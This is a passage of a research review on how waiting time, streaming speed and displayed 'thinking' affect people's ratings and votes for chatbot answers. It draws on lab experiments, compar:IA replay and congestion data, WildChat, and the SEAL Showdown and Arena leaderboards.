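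Expectations also matter. The benefit of a visible search began to decline after 30 seconds on the travel site and after 15 on the dating site. Buell and Norton think people were used to travel sites being slower because they search many airlines' databases, while a dating site searches only its own. They doubted anyone would be happy to wait 30 seconds for Google, whatever it displayed. By this reasoning, people's patience with a reasoning model would depend on how fast other chatbots were at the time.

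Being able to compare a fast option with a slow one also matters. When Efendić and colleagues looked only at the first prediction each participant saw in the studies that mixed speeds, slowness still helped a human forecaster but made no difference for an algorithm. People may not have known how long an algorithm normally takes until they saw a second prediction. In a separate study, 236 people saw either only fast or only slow football predictions. The first slow prediction scored 0.44 points lower than the first fast one, and by the twelfth the difference had grown to 0.78. People can therefore penalize slowness without a comparison, but comparison or experience seems to strengthen the penalty.

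### From services to a choice between two texts

A rater comparing two chatbot answers has much more information than most of these participants had. The travel sites returned identical flights, and participants did not see the predictions in the first group of forecasts, so they had little besides time to judge quality by. When a rater can read both answers and see that one is wrong, the wait should matter less. Timing should influence votes most when the rater cannot check the answers or does not know the subject, as with the Americans who judged English football. Buell and Norton cite earlier research finding that consumers use the length of a service to judge its quality when the outcome is hard to evaluate.

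The difficulty of the prompt affects whether the penalty would fall on careful reasoning. A rater may accept a 40-second wait for a proof but see the same wait for a synonym as a fault. If so, c would be low or negative on prompts where reasoning helps most and positive on those where it adds little. An average over all prompts could then show a penalty even though raters do not penalize reasoning on the questions that need it.

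What people see while they wait may matter as much as how long they wait. A model that hides its reasoning behind a progress indicator is much like the travel site with only a progress bar, the version that 23% of people chose at 60 seconds, while a model that displays its steps is more like the site that showed its search. Streaming differs from both because the user can start judging the answer before it is complete. Raters could therefore treat two models with the same latency differently because of what their interfaces show before the first token.

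When answers stream side by side, raters can compare their speeds directly, which made an algorithm's slowness easier to judge. A held-back display removes that comparison. What raters know about a particular model may also add to the effect, as it did over the 12 football predictions. Raters in an anonymous arena have little chance to form an opinion of a slow model, because the models change from one conversation to the next. Someone who works with the same assistant all day may come to distrust its slow answers more than a first-time rater would.

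## Controlled experiments with chatbots that answer at different speeds

Researchers have tested whether a wait still matters when people have a whole chatbot answer to read. They delayed answers for a set time, changed how fast the text appeared, or gave people something to look at while they waited. They mostly asked people to rate one chatbot at a time, so the results are only indirect evidence about how people vote between chatbots.

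### Two, nine or twenty seconds to the first word

Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month to one of three wait times. Each participant did three short writing tasks with help from a GPT-4o chatbot. About half did creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan for a school collaboration tool. The rest did advice tasks, such as finding what was missing from a memo that compared a promotion with an outside job offer.

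Each time a participant sent a prompt, the server held back the answer until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, then released it at 25 tokens per second. During the wait, the screen showed a pulsing cursor, with no label suggesting that the model was thinking. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and the longer waits gave it no extra time to work on the answer.

After the third task, participants rated the answers on seven qualities, using 7-point scales. They also said whether they had noticed any delay.

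| Time to first token | Thoughtfulness | 95% interval | Noticed a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 5.50 to 6.02 | 26.6% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 5.89 to 6.29 | 66.3% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | 5.93 to 6.29 | 81.5% |

Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds, and the 20-second group did not differ significantly from either. The wait had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust. It also did not change how many prompts people sent, which depended on the task and averaged 6.2 for creation and 5.1 for advice. Frustration stayed low at every speed.

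Thoughtfulness ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher in the 9-second group than in the 2-second group. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random member of the 9-second group would give a higher rating than a random member of the 2-second group about 59% of the time. A 59% share of votes would correspond to a lead of roughly 60 Elo points, but this only gives a sense of scale, because nobody in the experiment compared two answers.

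The results fit poorly with the idea that ratings fall by a fixed amount each time the wait doubles. If a 300-token answer were written at 25 tokens per second, writing would take 12 seconds and the total times would be 14, 21 and 32 seconds. Each increase is about 0.6 of a doubling, but the first raised thoughtfulness ratings by 0.33 points and the second by 0.02.

Tan and colleagues suggest that people took the pause as a sign of deliberation. They asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay how it had affected them. Of these, 43 (31%) described the AI as thinking or processing, while 63 (45%) said the delay had made little or no difference. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, and 7% found the wait frustrating or disruptive. Those 43 people are 18% of the whole sample, so this explanation for the higher ratings is plausible but not established.

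### How much the ratings say about votes

GPT-4o wrote a new answer to each prompt, although WSN (2026), New York University's student newspaper, reported that the output was identical at every speed. Random assignment should make the answers equally good on average, unless the wait changed what people asked. Twelve participants said they had adapted their prompting, seven of them in the 20-second group. One of the seven put as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid sending another. Fuller prompts, which a count of prompts would not detect, can produce better answers, so better answers may explain a little of the slower groups' higher rating.

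Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose median wait was more than 20% over the assigned one. The cutoff was therefore 2.4 seconds in the fastest group and 24 seconds in the slowest, so an extra half-second of network delay could exclude someone from the fastest group but would rarely do so in the slowest. The final groups were almost equal in size, at 79, 80 and 81 people, but the rule may have left the fastest group with better connections than the others.

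The statistical evidence is also modest. With seven ratings to test, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.007. The result for thoughtfulness is right at that limit (p = 0.007), and the result for usefulness is above it (p = 0.028).

Waiting was a minor inconvenience for these participants. They each sent five or six prompts, so the 20-second group waited less than two minutes longer in total than the 2-second group, in a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. They had no deadline and no other work to get back to.

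The result is hard to apply to votes, mainly because each person used a chatbot at only one speed and gave one set of ratings at the end. People in the 9-second group could compare the wait only with their memory of other chatbots. Raters who watch two answers stream side by side can compare speeds directly, and direct comparison seemed to strengthen the penalty for slow algorithms in the forecasting studies by Efendić and colleagues.

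Participants thought the delayed answers were more thoughtful, but their ratings of trust in the information were about the same at all three speeds. These ratings don't support the warning in NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, the university's own account of the experiment, that people may place undue trust in slower systems.

### Slow replies in spoken conversation

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which longer waits did clear harm. Fifty-four people at a university wore virtual-reality headsets and ran simulated errands, such as returning a shirt or checking into a hotel. They spoke aloud with nine characters, whose replies were written by a language model. The software needed about 1.5 seconds to respond, and the researchers added delays to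 create two slower speeds of 4 and 6.5 seconds.

During the wait, a character either stood attentively, showed a loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Every participant interacted with nine characters, one for each combination of speed and display. The researchers varied which character had which combination across participants.

When the characters stood and waited before replying, participants rated them as less competent after a 6.5-second delay than after a 1.5-second one. Participants also felt less engaged, had a worse impression of the character and were less willing to talk to it again. None of these ratings differed significantly between the 4-second and 1.5-second delays, although participants noticed that the 4-second replies were slower.

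The competence rating is hard to interpret because participants were asked whether they agreed that the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive". Silence makes a character less interactive whatever it eventually says, so a lower score may not mean that people thought less of its answers.

At the end, participants named their favourite and least favourite character. If speed had made no difference, each speed would have received about 18 of the 54 choices.

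| Delay before the character spoke | Favourite | Least favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 31 | 9 |
| 4 seconds | 12 | 12 |
| 6.5 seconds | 11 | 33 |

When asked why, 25 people mentioned their favourite's fast responses. The favourites give a rough price for a doubled wait, if we count only the time before the character spoke and treat the choices like votes between the fastest and slowest speeds:

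c = ln(31 / 11) / log2(6.5 / 1.5) ≈ 0.49

This is twice the value that would cancel a careful answer's 65% win rate in the earlier example. But it comes from only 42 choices, and almost all of the drop occurs between 1.5 and 4 seconds. In addition, participants were choosing which chatbot they had liked talking to, rather than which of two texts was better.

The thinking gestures made replies seem quicker at the two slower speeds, but they did not significantly improve ratings of competence, engagement or overall impression. The loading icon had no significant effect on any rating. Neither display showed progress, unlike the running list of fares on Buell and Norton's travel site.

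### Does speech explain the difference?

The length of the wait can't explain why the two experiments had conflicting results. Tan and colleagues' participants gave better ratings after waiting 9 seconds than after waiting 2, and 9 seconds is longer than any delay in the experiment with the characters.

Speech is a plausible reason. Maslych and colleagues cite research showing that people in conversation usually reply within a second, and that a silence of more than four seconds can signal a breakdown. A listener may take a pause of about five seconds as a negative answer. Typed conversation has no such rhythm. After sending a prompt, a person can reread the task or look away, and an empty screen doesn't signal a breakdown the way silence does in speech.

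But the experiments also differ in what participants could compare. Maslych and colleagues' participants experienced three speeds within about half an hour and learned that the same kind of character could answer in 1.5 seconds, whereas Tan and colleagues' participants experienced only one speed. Participants also rated different things: a social encounter in Maslych and colleagues' experiment and written help in Tan and colleagues'. Neither experiment compared speech with text, so we can't say how much of the difference in results comes from speech.

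This uncertainty matters for preference labels because raters who watch two answers stream side by side read text, as in the experiment where waiting helped, but can also compare speeds, as in the one where it hurt. If waiting hurt because the experiment used speech, chatbot raters may credit a slow answer or ignore the delay, but if it hurt because people could compare speeds, they may mark the slow answer down.

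### What users expect

People don't always welcome a delay, even in text chat. In *Faster is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues found that a chatbot seemed more human and left users more satisfied when its delays were longer for more complex messages. According to Chen and colleagues, a later laboratory experiment by the same researchers had different results for novice and experienced users.

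In that experiment, published in 2022, 202 students typed questions to a chatbot that helped them choose a mobile phone plan. It replied either in less than half a second or after an average of 2.3 seconds. The researchers measured social presence, the sense of being in contact with another person, on a 7-point scale. The delay raised social presence by 0.69 points among students who had never used a chatbot and lowered it by 0.51 points among those who had. By changing social presence, the delay also made novices more willing to use the chatbot and experienced users slightly less willing.

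Experienced users rated the instant chatbot 1.13 points higher than novices did, but the two groups rated the delayed one about equally. The researchers' explanation is that novices expected the pace of a human typist, while experienced users had learned that chatbots answer at once.

By this logic, today's raters should dislike delays, since nearly all of them have used chatbots, but Tan and colleagues recruited only regular users, who rated the slower answers as more thoughtful. Expectations may have changed since 2022, when the chatbots that students knew usually answered instantly. Users of large language models are used to waiting a few seconds. An answer can also have less social presence, meaning that it feels less human, without seeming worse. Tan and colleagues expect people to adjust again as models get faster, which could make them less likely to see fast answers as shallow.

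Pauses may also work better when they fit the conversation. In *Hear You in Silence* (2026), people took more turns and disclosed more about their feelings when a text-based agent adapted its pauses to the context. One participant appreciated having more time to read line by line. However, these are signs of engagement in an emotional conversation, so they are weak evidence of how a rater would judge code or a proof.

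### How fast the text appears

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, varied how fast the text appeared instead of the delay before it. They asked 297 people to imagine writing a story or a document for a tourist agency, and to click a button for an AI continuation. GPT-4 had written the continuations in advance, and the researchers randomly matched them with the different paces, so any consistent difference in people's reactions between paces is an effect of speed.

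Text appeared one character at a time at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute. Each participant saw all three speeds and rated each text after it had fully appeared. The average ratings below are on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Words per minute | Tokens per second | Text quality | Reading comfort | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.6 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 600 | 13 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| 6,000 | 133 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

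Participants gave the highest quality rating to the middle pace, which is slightly faster than most people read, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted that pace would not affect perceived quality. The middle pace scored 0.14 points higher than the fastest, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. That is roughly half the thoughtfulness gain in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Pace made no significant difference to how much participants trusted the AI or would want to use it.

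Some participants thought the machine was doing more work when it wrote slowly. One said the slow pace created an illusion that the computer was using more power. Another thought the faster versions often lacked depth, although the texts had been randomly assigned to speeds. Many others preferred slower text because they liked to read along and could not keep up with the fastest version. Readers can therefore prefer a slow answer because it is easier to follow, even if they don't assume that more effort went into it.

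This pace effect would not specifically penalize careful reasoning, which delays the first token but does not slow the writing that follows. If the result holds for votes, a model that fills the screen in a second and one that writes very slowly may both lose slightly to a model that writes near reading speed. However, participants only imagined that they were writing, and they judged one short passage at a time. A rater comparing two long answers may be happy to get the whole text at once.

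Chen and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Jin and Gong (2026), in which people accepted AI answers more readily when the text appeared word by word instead of line by line, because they felt more immersed. The advantage was smaller when they needed to understand the content. Raters have to understand an answer to judge it well, so such effects may be weakest when they judge most carefully.

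### What people see before the answer

Tan and colleagues deliberately showed no message during the wait, but many reasoning models now show a summary of their thinking. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested how such displays affect people who ask a chatbot for help with a personal problem. Each participant discussed a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two groups saw a pane of "thinking" for 5 seconds before the chatbot's suggestion. The text mentioned empathy and a safe environment for one group, and expert guidance and evidence for the other. A control group saw no thinking. The model received the same instructions for writing its suggestions in all three groups.

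Participants described the chatbot with the empathetic pane as warm and caring, and the one with the expert pane as trustworthy and competent. They found the chatbot without a pane unengaging and thought it made little effort. Both panes stayed on screen for 5 seconds, so the difference between them came from their wording rather than the wait.

The panes contained statements of intent, such as a promise of expert guidance, but no reasoning about the problem, so a chatbot could show them without doing any extra work. They still changed how competent the chatbot seemed, which suggests that raters could give a model credit for displaying its thinking whether or not the thinking improved its answer. Tan and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which showing a simple label during a pause, such as "Analyzing your request...", increased trust and perceived transparency.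 If a comparison site shows one model's thinking and hides another's, that difference could affect ratings, and a record of waiting times won't capture it.

These experiments don't show what happens when only one of two competing answers starts late. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question how a delay before the first word combines with the way the text then appears, and they recommend varying the two separately. Their data from compar:IA are closer to what a live rater faces, because visitors voted between two answers, and whether one of them streamed or appeared all at once was sometimes random.

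## Votes on the same answers delivered at different speeds

In October 2024, the French government opened compar:IA, a site for comparing anonymous AI models, partly to collect preference labels in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had more than 300,000 visitors by February 2026 and was widely used in schools and universities. Visitors don't need an account and aren't paid. The French Ministry of Culture has published over 675,000 pairs of answers and about 208,000 preferences, along with details such as latency.

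Termignon and colleagues, who run the site, say that latency may bias its votes. They suggest that faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable, and that slower ones "may negatively impact user preference independently of content quality". They did not test this, although the site's Bradley-Terry leaderboard is based on those votes.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea using two incidental variations in the site's response speed. For a time, the site answered some repeated prompts with stored text that appeared almost at once. On some days, a model was slower than usual for everyone, whatever they asked.

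### A random draw between fresh and stored answers

In March 2026, compar:IA began storing the first answers in its conversations to save money. When a visitor typed a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the software chose at random between requesting a fresh answer and replaying a stored one. It chose separately for each side of the screen, so a visitor could get two fresh answers, two replays or one of each.

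The developers wanted replays to look like ordinary streaming, so their code split the stored text into about fifteen pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each. But a fault in the server cut a pause short whenever the other model produced text. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer to the same set of prompts. Visitors who got a replay and a fresh answer usually saw the replay appear immediately while the fresh answer was still being written.

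Chance determined whether a visitor got a replay or a fresh answer, so the two should be equally good on average for the same prompt. Chen and colleagues used the public records to identify 11,699 answers that the site could have replayed, and 65% of these were replays. Within the same model and prompt, the replays were only about 1% longer than the fresh answers, and similar visitors saw both.

In 474 decisive votes (those that picked a winner rather than a tie) between a replay and a fresh answer, the replay won 22%, a deficit of about 220 Elo points. In the main estimate, which compares answers to the same prompt and adjusts for which models were competing, being replayed lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval roughly 17 to 34). When both answers were fresh, or both were replays, the left and right sides won about equally often.

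### The same text, winning and losing

Every replay repeats an answer that another visitor had seen fresh, so Chen and colleagues could also compare votes on the same text in both forms. They found 265 texts that had received decisive votes in each. With each text weighted equally, the texts won 57% of their votes when visitors watched them stream and 29% when they appeared as replays, a difference equivalent to about 200 Elo points. Nobody assigned the texts to the two forms at random, but the comparison rules out worse text as the reason the replays lost.

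Voters on compar:IA can tick words that describe each answer. When a text appeared as a replay, voters were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, even though the text was the same. Voters ticked these words as they voted, so they may have been justifying their vote rather than reporting what they believed. Either way, developers can't count on raters' stated reasons to reveal a speed effect.

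### Did the replays change who voted?

To check whether selective voting could explain the result, Chen and colleagues calculated Lee bounds, the limits mentioned earlier on how large or small the effect could be.

The method comes from a study of job training, *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008), which examined whether Job Corps, a US programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. Researchers had assigned access to the programme at random, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme may affect who finds a job. Comparing employed people in the two groups could therefore mean comparing different kinds of people. Votes have the same problem, because we learn visitors' preferences only if they vote.

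The calculation for compar:IA uses conversations in which the site could have replayed exactly one of the answers. When it did, 32.2% of the conversations ended in a decisive vote. When it generated a fresh answer instead, 29.0% did. The replay therefore seems to have brought in extra voters, who made up about a tenth of those who voted after a replay:

(32.2 − 29.0) / 32.2 ≈ 0.10

We can't tell which votes were the extra ones, so the method calculates the result for the two extreme cases. Out of every 100 decisive votes, the replay won 20.6. If the 10 extra votes all went against it, it won 20.6 of the other 90, or 23%. If they all went in its favour, it won 10.6 of the other 90, or 12%. A fresh answer in the same position won 51.7%. Using unrounded figures, Chen and colleagues put the effect of a replay between −39.6 and −28.9 points. Allowing for chance widens the range to −52.4 to −20.3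 points, so a change in who voted can't explain the whole penalty.

These limits apply to visitors who would have cast a decisive vote in either case. They assume that a replay pushes everyone in the same direction, which may be false, since the contrast on the screen could help some visitors pick a winner and discourage others. Without that assumption, we would have no useful limits here. Lee explains that the alternative method works only if the shares of observed outcomes in the two groups total more than 100%. On compar:IA they total about 61%.

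But a simpler check doesn't depend on who voted, because it counts all conversations, including those without a vote. A replay lowered the share of them that the answer won by 1.5 points, from 11.2%, and raised the share that it lost by 2.3 points, from 11.0%. These changes are small because most conversations ended in a tie or without a vote, but they are in the same direction.

### A burst of text is not a short wait

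compar:IA shows neither answer until both models have begun, so visitors waited equally long for the first words of a replay and of the fresh answer beside it. The difference was in how the rest of the text arrived. A replay finished sooner, but visitors couldn't watch the answer being written or read along, so the votes don't establish that people prefer slow answers.

*Andes* (2024), a paper about systems that stream AI text, similarly divides a user's time into waiting and then reading. Once the user is reading, text that arrives faster than they read doesn't improve the experience. On this view, a replay had little to gain from finishing in 0.3 seconds, but that doesn't explain why it lost.

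Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Visitors may have thought that less work had gone into an answer that appeared at once, as with the travel sites that returned flights without a visible search. Or they may have found such an answer harder to follow and skimmed it. The second explanation has some support from research on early computer displays, cited by Zhou and colleagues, in which people understood text better when it appeared at 30 characters per second than at 15 or 960.

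However, Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their own experiment. The gap in rated quality between their middle and fastest speeds would correspond to a vote of about 55 to 45, compared with 78 to 22 on compar:IA. Unlike their participants, compar:IA visitors could see a second answer still being written.

That contrast explains part of the penalty. Visitors can give individual answers a thumbs-up, and 5.6% of answers got one when both answers were fresh. The rate for replays was 3.0 percentage points lower when the other answer was fresh, and 1.4 points lower when the other answer was also a replay. So visitors gave replays fewer thumbs-ups even with no fresh answer to compare them with, but about half of the 3.0-point drop depended on the comparison.

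Another possible cause is that some visitors had already seen the text, on their own screen or a classmate's. Many of the repeated prompts were exercises that people copied word for word, and a text was typically replayed within an hour of its fresh appearance. Chen and colleagues excluded prompts about dates and current events, for which a stored answer could be out of date, and the penalty hardly changed (24.7 points), but this check doesn't account for visitors who recognised the text.

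The prompts were also unusual. The ten most common ones supplied 62% of the answers the site could have replayed, and many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. But replays also lost points on long answers. More than half of the decisive votes were on pairs that averaged over 1,500 characters, and replays lost 48 points in those pairs, compared with 19 for answers under 300 characters. A separate test found no clear trend with length, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

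The experiment provides little evidence about careful reasoning, because a replay and its fresh original contain the same reasoning by the same model. But it shows that delivery alone can change a large share of votes, and that the faster answer can lose.

### Using congestion to study longer waits

Chen and colleagues studied how waiting affects votes on answers that people watch being written, using 324,029 conversations from February 2025 to May 2026 in which both first answers were fresh.

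To separate the effect of waiting from the effect of content, the researchers used the model, the month, the length of the answer and the length of its reasoning to predict how long each answer should take. They called the part of the wait that the prediction didn't explain "slowness". An answer with a slowness of 0.7 took about twice as long as predicted.

Even then, a model might take longer over some kinds of text than others, and those kinds might be better or worse. To get around this, the researchers used an instrument, which is something that affects the vote only by changing the wait. Their instrument was how slow the same model was for other visitors that day, compared with other models. If a company's servers are overloaded one day, its model slows down for everyone. If the model also wins fewer votes than usual against the same opponents, and nothing else about the visitors or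 the answers has changed, the delay is the likely reason. A fault in compar:IA's server added to the congestion, because a slow response from one provider could hold up other visitors' requests.

Visitors' prompts on congested days were similar in length and topic to those on other days, which supports the method. But the models wrote about 1% less reasoning on a day when answers took 10% longer. If that made the answers worse, the method would overstate the effect of the wait on votes.

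### How large a penalty the votes allow

The vote analysis covers 80,205 decisive votes. Chen and colleagues report effects per log unit, or a wait 2.7 times as long. For two evenly matched answers, the table converts these to the effect of a doubled wait and to c, the penalty for a doubled wait in the voting equation. "All slowness" uses every difference in slowness between the two answers, and "congestion only" uses the instrument.

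| Analysis | Change in chance of winning, in points | 95% interval | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, all slowness | +0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 | −0.01 |
| Main, congestion only | −2.0 | −5.4 to +1.4 | 0.08 |
| Alternative, all slowness | −0.7 | −1.2 to −0.1 | 0.03 |
| Alternative, congestion only | −4.6 | −8.9 to −0.2 | 0.18 |

The main and alternative analyses differ in how they account for the strength of the models. The main analysis uses separate baselines for model A on the left with B on the right and for the reverse, so it takes into account that one model may be stronger. The alternative uses one baseline for the pair, whichever side A is on. The main analysis is better, because in the alternative a weak model that happened to be congested could seem to lose because of the delay. But the choice greatly affects the result. The alternative congestion estimate is −6.6 points per log unit (standard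 error 3.2), a statistically significant penalty for slowness.

Chen and colleagues conclude that voters did not detectably favor answers for taking longer. Their main interval rules out a large reward for slow answers, but not a sizeable penalty. In the earlier example, a careful answer would win 65% of votes at equal waits but takes 30 seconds to its rival's 5. With the main congestion estimate, it would win 60%. Across the interval, its share could be as high as 68% or as low as 51%, in which case the wait would cancel almost all of its lead.

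The estimates that use all slowness, whatever its cause, are close to zero, but they could miss a penalty for slowness if the things that make a model unusually slow on a particular answer also tend to make that answer better. The congestion estimates avoid this problem but are much less precise.

These estimates also depend on small changes in the wait. A typical swing in congestion lengthened the wait by only about 10%. Doubling it would take about seven such swings, so the figures for a doubled wait are extrapolations. Many compar:IA visitors may not have noticed an extra 10%, which is at the edge of what attentive listeners could detect in the research that Miller cited. If people punish only delays that stand out, this method could miss much of the effect of a wait six times as long.

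### The wait for reasoning is mostly missing

The estimates are even less informative about delays caused by reasoning, because the researchers removed the time explained by the length of the reasoning before measuring slowness. A model that took 40 seconds because it wrote a lot of reasoning therefore counts as no slower than usual. The remaining differences come from things like busy servers.

The display also hides which model caused the initial wait, because neither answer begins to appear until the slower model is ready. Hidden reasoning lengthens this wait, which Tan and colleagues varied in the laboratory. When a model's reasoning is available, compar:IA shows it in a panel above the answer, so visitors have something to read and may give the model credit for visible work.

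compar:IA's votes are therefore a test of whether people punish an answer that is written slowly or finishes late. They don't test what happens when one answer appears at once and the other leaves an empty space for half a minute.

### Longer answers win despite the extra time

Text length had a much clearer effect than slowness. In the alternative analysis, an answer one log unit longer than its rival won 13.9 points more often (standard error 0.4). This means an answer twice as long won about 10 points more often, roughly double the largest of the four estimated penalties for a doubled wait.

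Chen and colleagues measured slowness after allowing for length, so the 13.9-point gain for longer answers already includes any effect of the extra writing time on visitors' votes. Visitors chose longer answers by a wide margin even though they usually had to wait longer for them to finish. Some of those answers were probably better, so the margin doesn't purely reflect a taste for length. Still, a reasoning model that writes longer answers could gain more votes from their length than it loses by finishing late.

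The thumbs ratings hint at impatience more clearly than the votes do. Visitors gave a thumbs-down to 2.8% of answers, and the congestion estimate implies that doubling the wait raises this share by about 0.4 percentage points. When an answer was unusually slow, its rival also got slightly more thumbs-up. Chen and colleagues explain that visitors could react to the finished answer while the other was still arriving.

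On compar:IA, an early thumbs-up for an individual answer resembles early voting on a small scale. The site offers the final vote only to visitors who haven't reacted to an individual answer, so the thumbs-up removes the conversation from the vote analysis. It can still affect the ranking, because the leaderboard described by Termignon and colleagues counts these reactions as well as votes.

### Impatience after the answer

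There is clearer evidence that waiting discouraged visitors from asking a second question. About 23% of compar:IA visitors asked one. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling the wait for the first answers lowered this share by 1.3 percentage points, which is roughly one in eighteen of the visitors who would otherwise have asked. The congestion method gives a similar estimate, but with a wide margin of error.

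The loss was concentrated in the longest waits. The researchers sorted conversations into ten equal groups by slowness. In the fastest eight groups, where median waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds, the share of visitors who continued stayed within half a point of the fastest group's share. It was 0.9 points lower in the ninth group, with a median wait of 55 seconds, and 3.6 points lower in the slowest, with a median of 111 seconds. This looks more like visitors running out of patience than like a fixed drop each time the wait doubles.

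Slow answers did not measurably change how many visitors voted. The congestion estimate is zero, with a standard error of 0.8 points per log unit, which is some evidence against selective voting. But the public data contain only completed answers, so the analysis could miss visitors who gave up while a model was still writing. Different kinds of people may also have voted when answers were slow, even if the number of votes stayed the same.

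People on a comparison site know they are testing models, and they may be more patient than someone who needs an answer. Chen and colleagues therefore also studied WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their chats. Its users talked to one model at a time and gave no ratings. The analysis covers 4.4 million replies from April 2023 to July 2025, with a median wait of 6 seconds.

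Users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. The researchers again used congestion as an instrument, this time comparing models in use during the same hour. A slowdown equivalent to going from 6 to 18 seconds lowered the chance of another message by 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7. When they compared only replies to the same internet address, which usually means the same person or household, the drop was 6.7 points.

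Unlike on compar:IA, most of the drop in users continuing came with the first small slowdown. Users were 1.4 points less likely to continue after replies in the second-fastest tenth than after those in the fastest, and 2.2 points less likely after those in the slowest. This may be because people used to replies within a few seconds react to a small slowdown, while visitors to a comparison site tolerate half a minute.

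The WildChat result depends heavily on older models. The congestion estimate was a clear drop of 1.9 points for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4 and later models it was a rise of 1.3 points that could easily be chance. A missing message is also hard to interpret. The user may have left because the wait was annoying, or may have used the time to read a long answer and found that it settled the question.

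## Loading time and reasoning models on chat leaderboards

The compar:IA analysis of slowness left out the time that models spend reasoning. Chat leaderboards include that time, because their visitors compare reasoning models with faster ones under ordinary conditions. These votes can't isolate the effect of the wait, but they show whether slow reasoning models lose votes overall.

### Longer loading went with more wins

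Scale AI's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, offers the most direct evidence because it recorded how long each answer took to load. While a user chats with one model, the software occasionally offers a side-by-side streaming comparison with a second. In September 2025, the company fitted this version of the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds(A beats B) = βA − βB + γ1 × (difference in length) + γ2 × (difference in formatting) + γ3 × (difference in loading time)

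Here β is a model's strength, and each γ measures how strongly a trait is associated with winning when the other traits are equal. If raters punished slow answers, and nothing else linked loading time to votes, γ3 would be negative. Scale AI found that it was positive, so slower answers won more often. The company published the direction of this association but not its size, and did not separate time to first token from writing time.

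Scale AI doubts that users like latency itself. It suggests that users may subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer, much as some of Tan and colleagues' participants interpreted a pause as deliberation. It also warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the association.

Prompt difficulty is a likely confounder, because the formula gives each model a single strength for all prompts. Suppose a reasoning model takes 5 seconds longer than its rival on easy prompts and wins half the votes. On hard prompts it takes 40 seconds longer and wins 65%, because its answers are better. Longer loading then goes with more wins even if every rater ignores the wait. A regression on these votes would estimate that each extra second adds about 0.018 to the log-odds of winning, and would wrongly predict that the reasoning model wins only 48% of votes at equal loading times.

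The users may also have been unusually patient. They could skip a comparison before seeing either answer, so people in a hurry could opt out. One of the two answers always came from the model they were already using, and someone who chats with a slow model has presumably accepted its pace.

### How the adjustment moved Claude models

On Showdown, adjusting for loading time mostly lowered slow models in the ranking, whereas it should have raised them if slowness lost them votes. The ranking included three Claude models both with and without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a reasoning stage that users can turn on. A model's rank is one more than the number of models that clearly outscore it, so models can share a rank.

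| Model | Rank with no adjustment | Adjusted for loading time only | Adjusted for all three traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Opus 4.1, plain | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Opus 4, thinking | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Opus 4, plain | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4, thinking | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4, plain | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Adjusting for loading time alone drops Opus 4.1 with thinking from 2nd to 7th, which probably overstates how much loading time helped its ranking. Users strongly preferred long answers, which take longer to load, so this adjustment also removes some of the benefit of length. With all three adjustments, the model ranks 3rd.

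The unadjusted ranks are more informative about impatience because they include any effect of the wait on votes. In these ranks, the thinking version tied with the plain one in two pairs and ranked lower in the third, so thinking brought no visible gain overall. After all three adjustments, the plain versions led by 26 to 42 points, which would give them 54 to 56% of votes.

Scale AI's finding that thinking helped mainly on difficult prompts comes from votes that directly compared the thinking and plain versions. A language model sorted the prompts into five levels of difficulty, and thinking helped on the top two, which cover questions requiring an advanced degree or more. Such questions were too rare to change the overall result. Coding made up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning tasks 4.0%.

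On the easier prompts, thinking may not have improved the answers, or it may have improved them slightly and the wait cancelled the gain. The votes would be the same in either case, but the implications for training are very different.

### Reasoning models gain ground on expert prompts

Arena has found a similar pattern with many more models. In November 2025 it introduced a separate ranking for the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this ranking with the general one for 139 models that scored above 1,300, using style-adjusted data from 1 December 2025. The 42 thinking models scored a median of 15 points higher with experts than with general users, while the 97 other models scored a median of 9 points lower. If two models were otherwise evenly matched, a 24-point advantage would give one of them about 53% of the wins.

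If models reason for longer on hard prompts, any penalty for waiting should be larger on those prompts. Thinking models still gained ground, so better answers must have outweighed any extra penalty, unless the experts were more patient. Experts may also be better at recognising a careful answer, which would raise *a*, the weight of quality in the voting equation.

However, the two groups of models differ in more than reasoning. Google's models without thinking included its small, open Gemma models, which scored 33 to 70 points lower with experts. Reasoning models also didn't always gain more with experts. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without thinking, more than any other model, and about 52 with thinking. The early reasoning model o1-preview lost 11 points.

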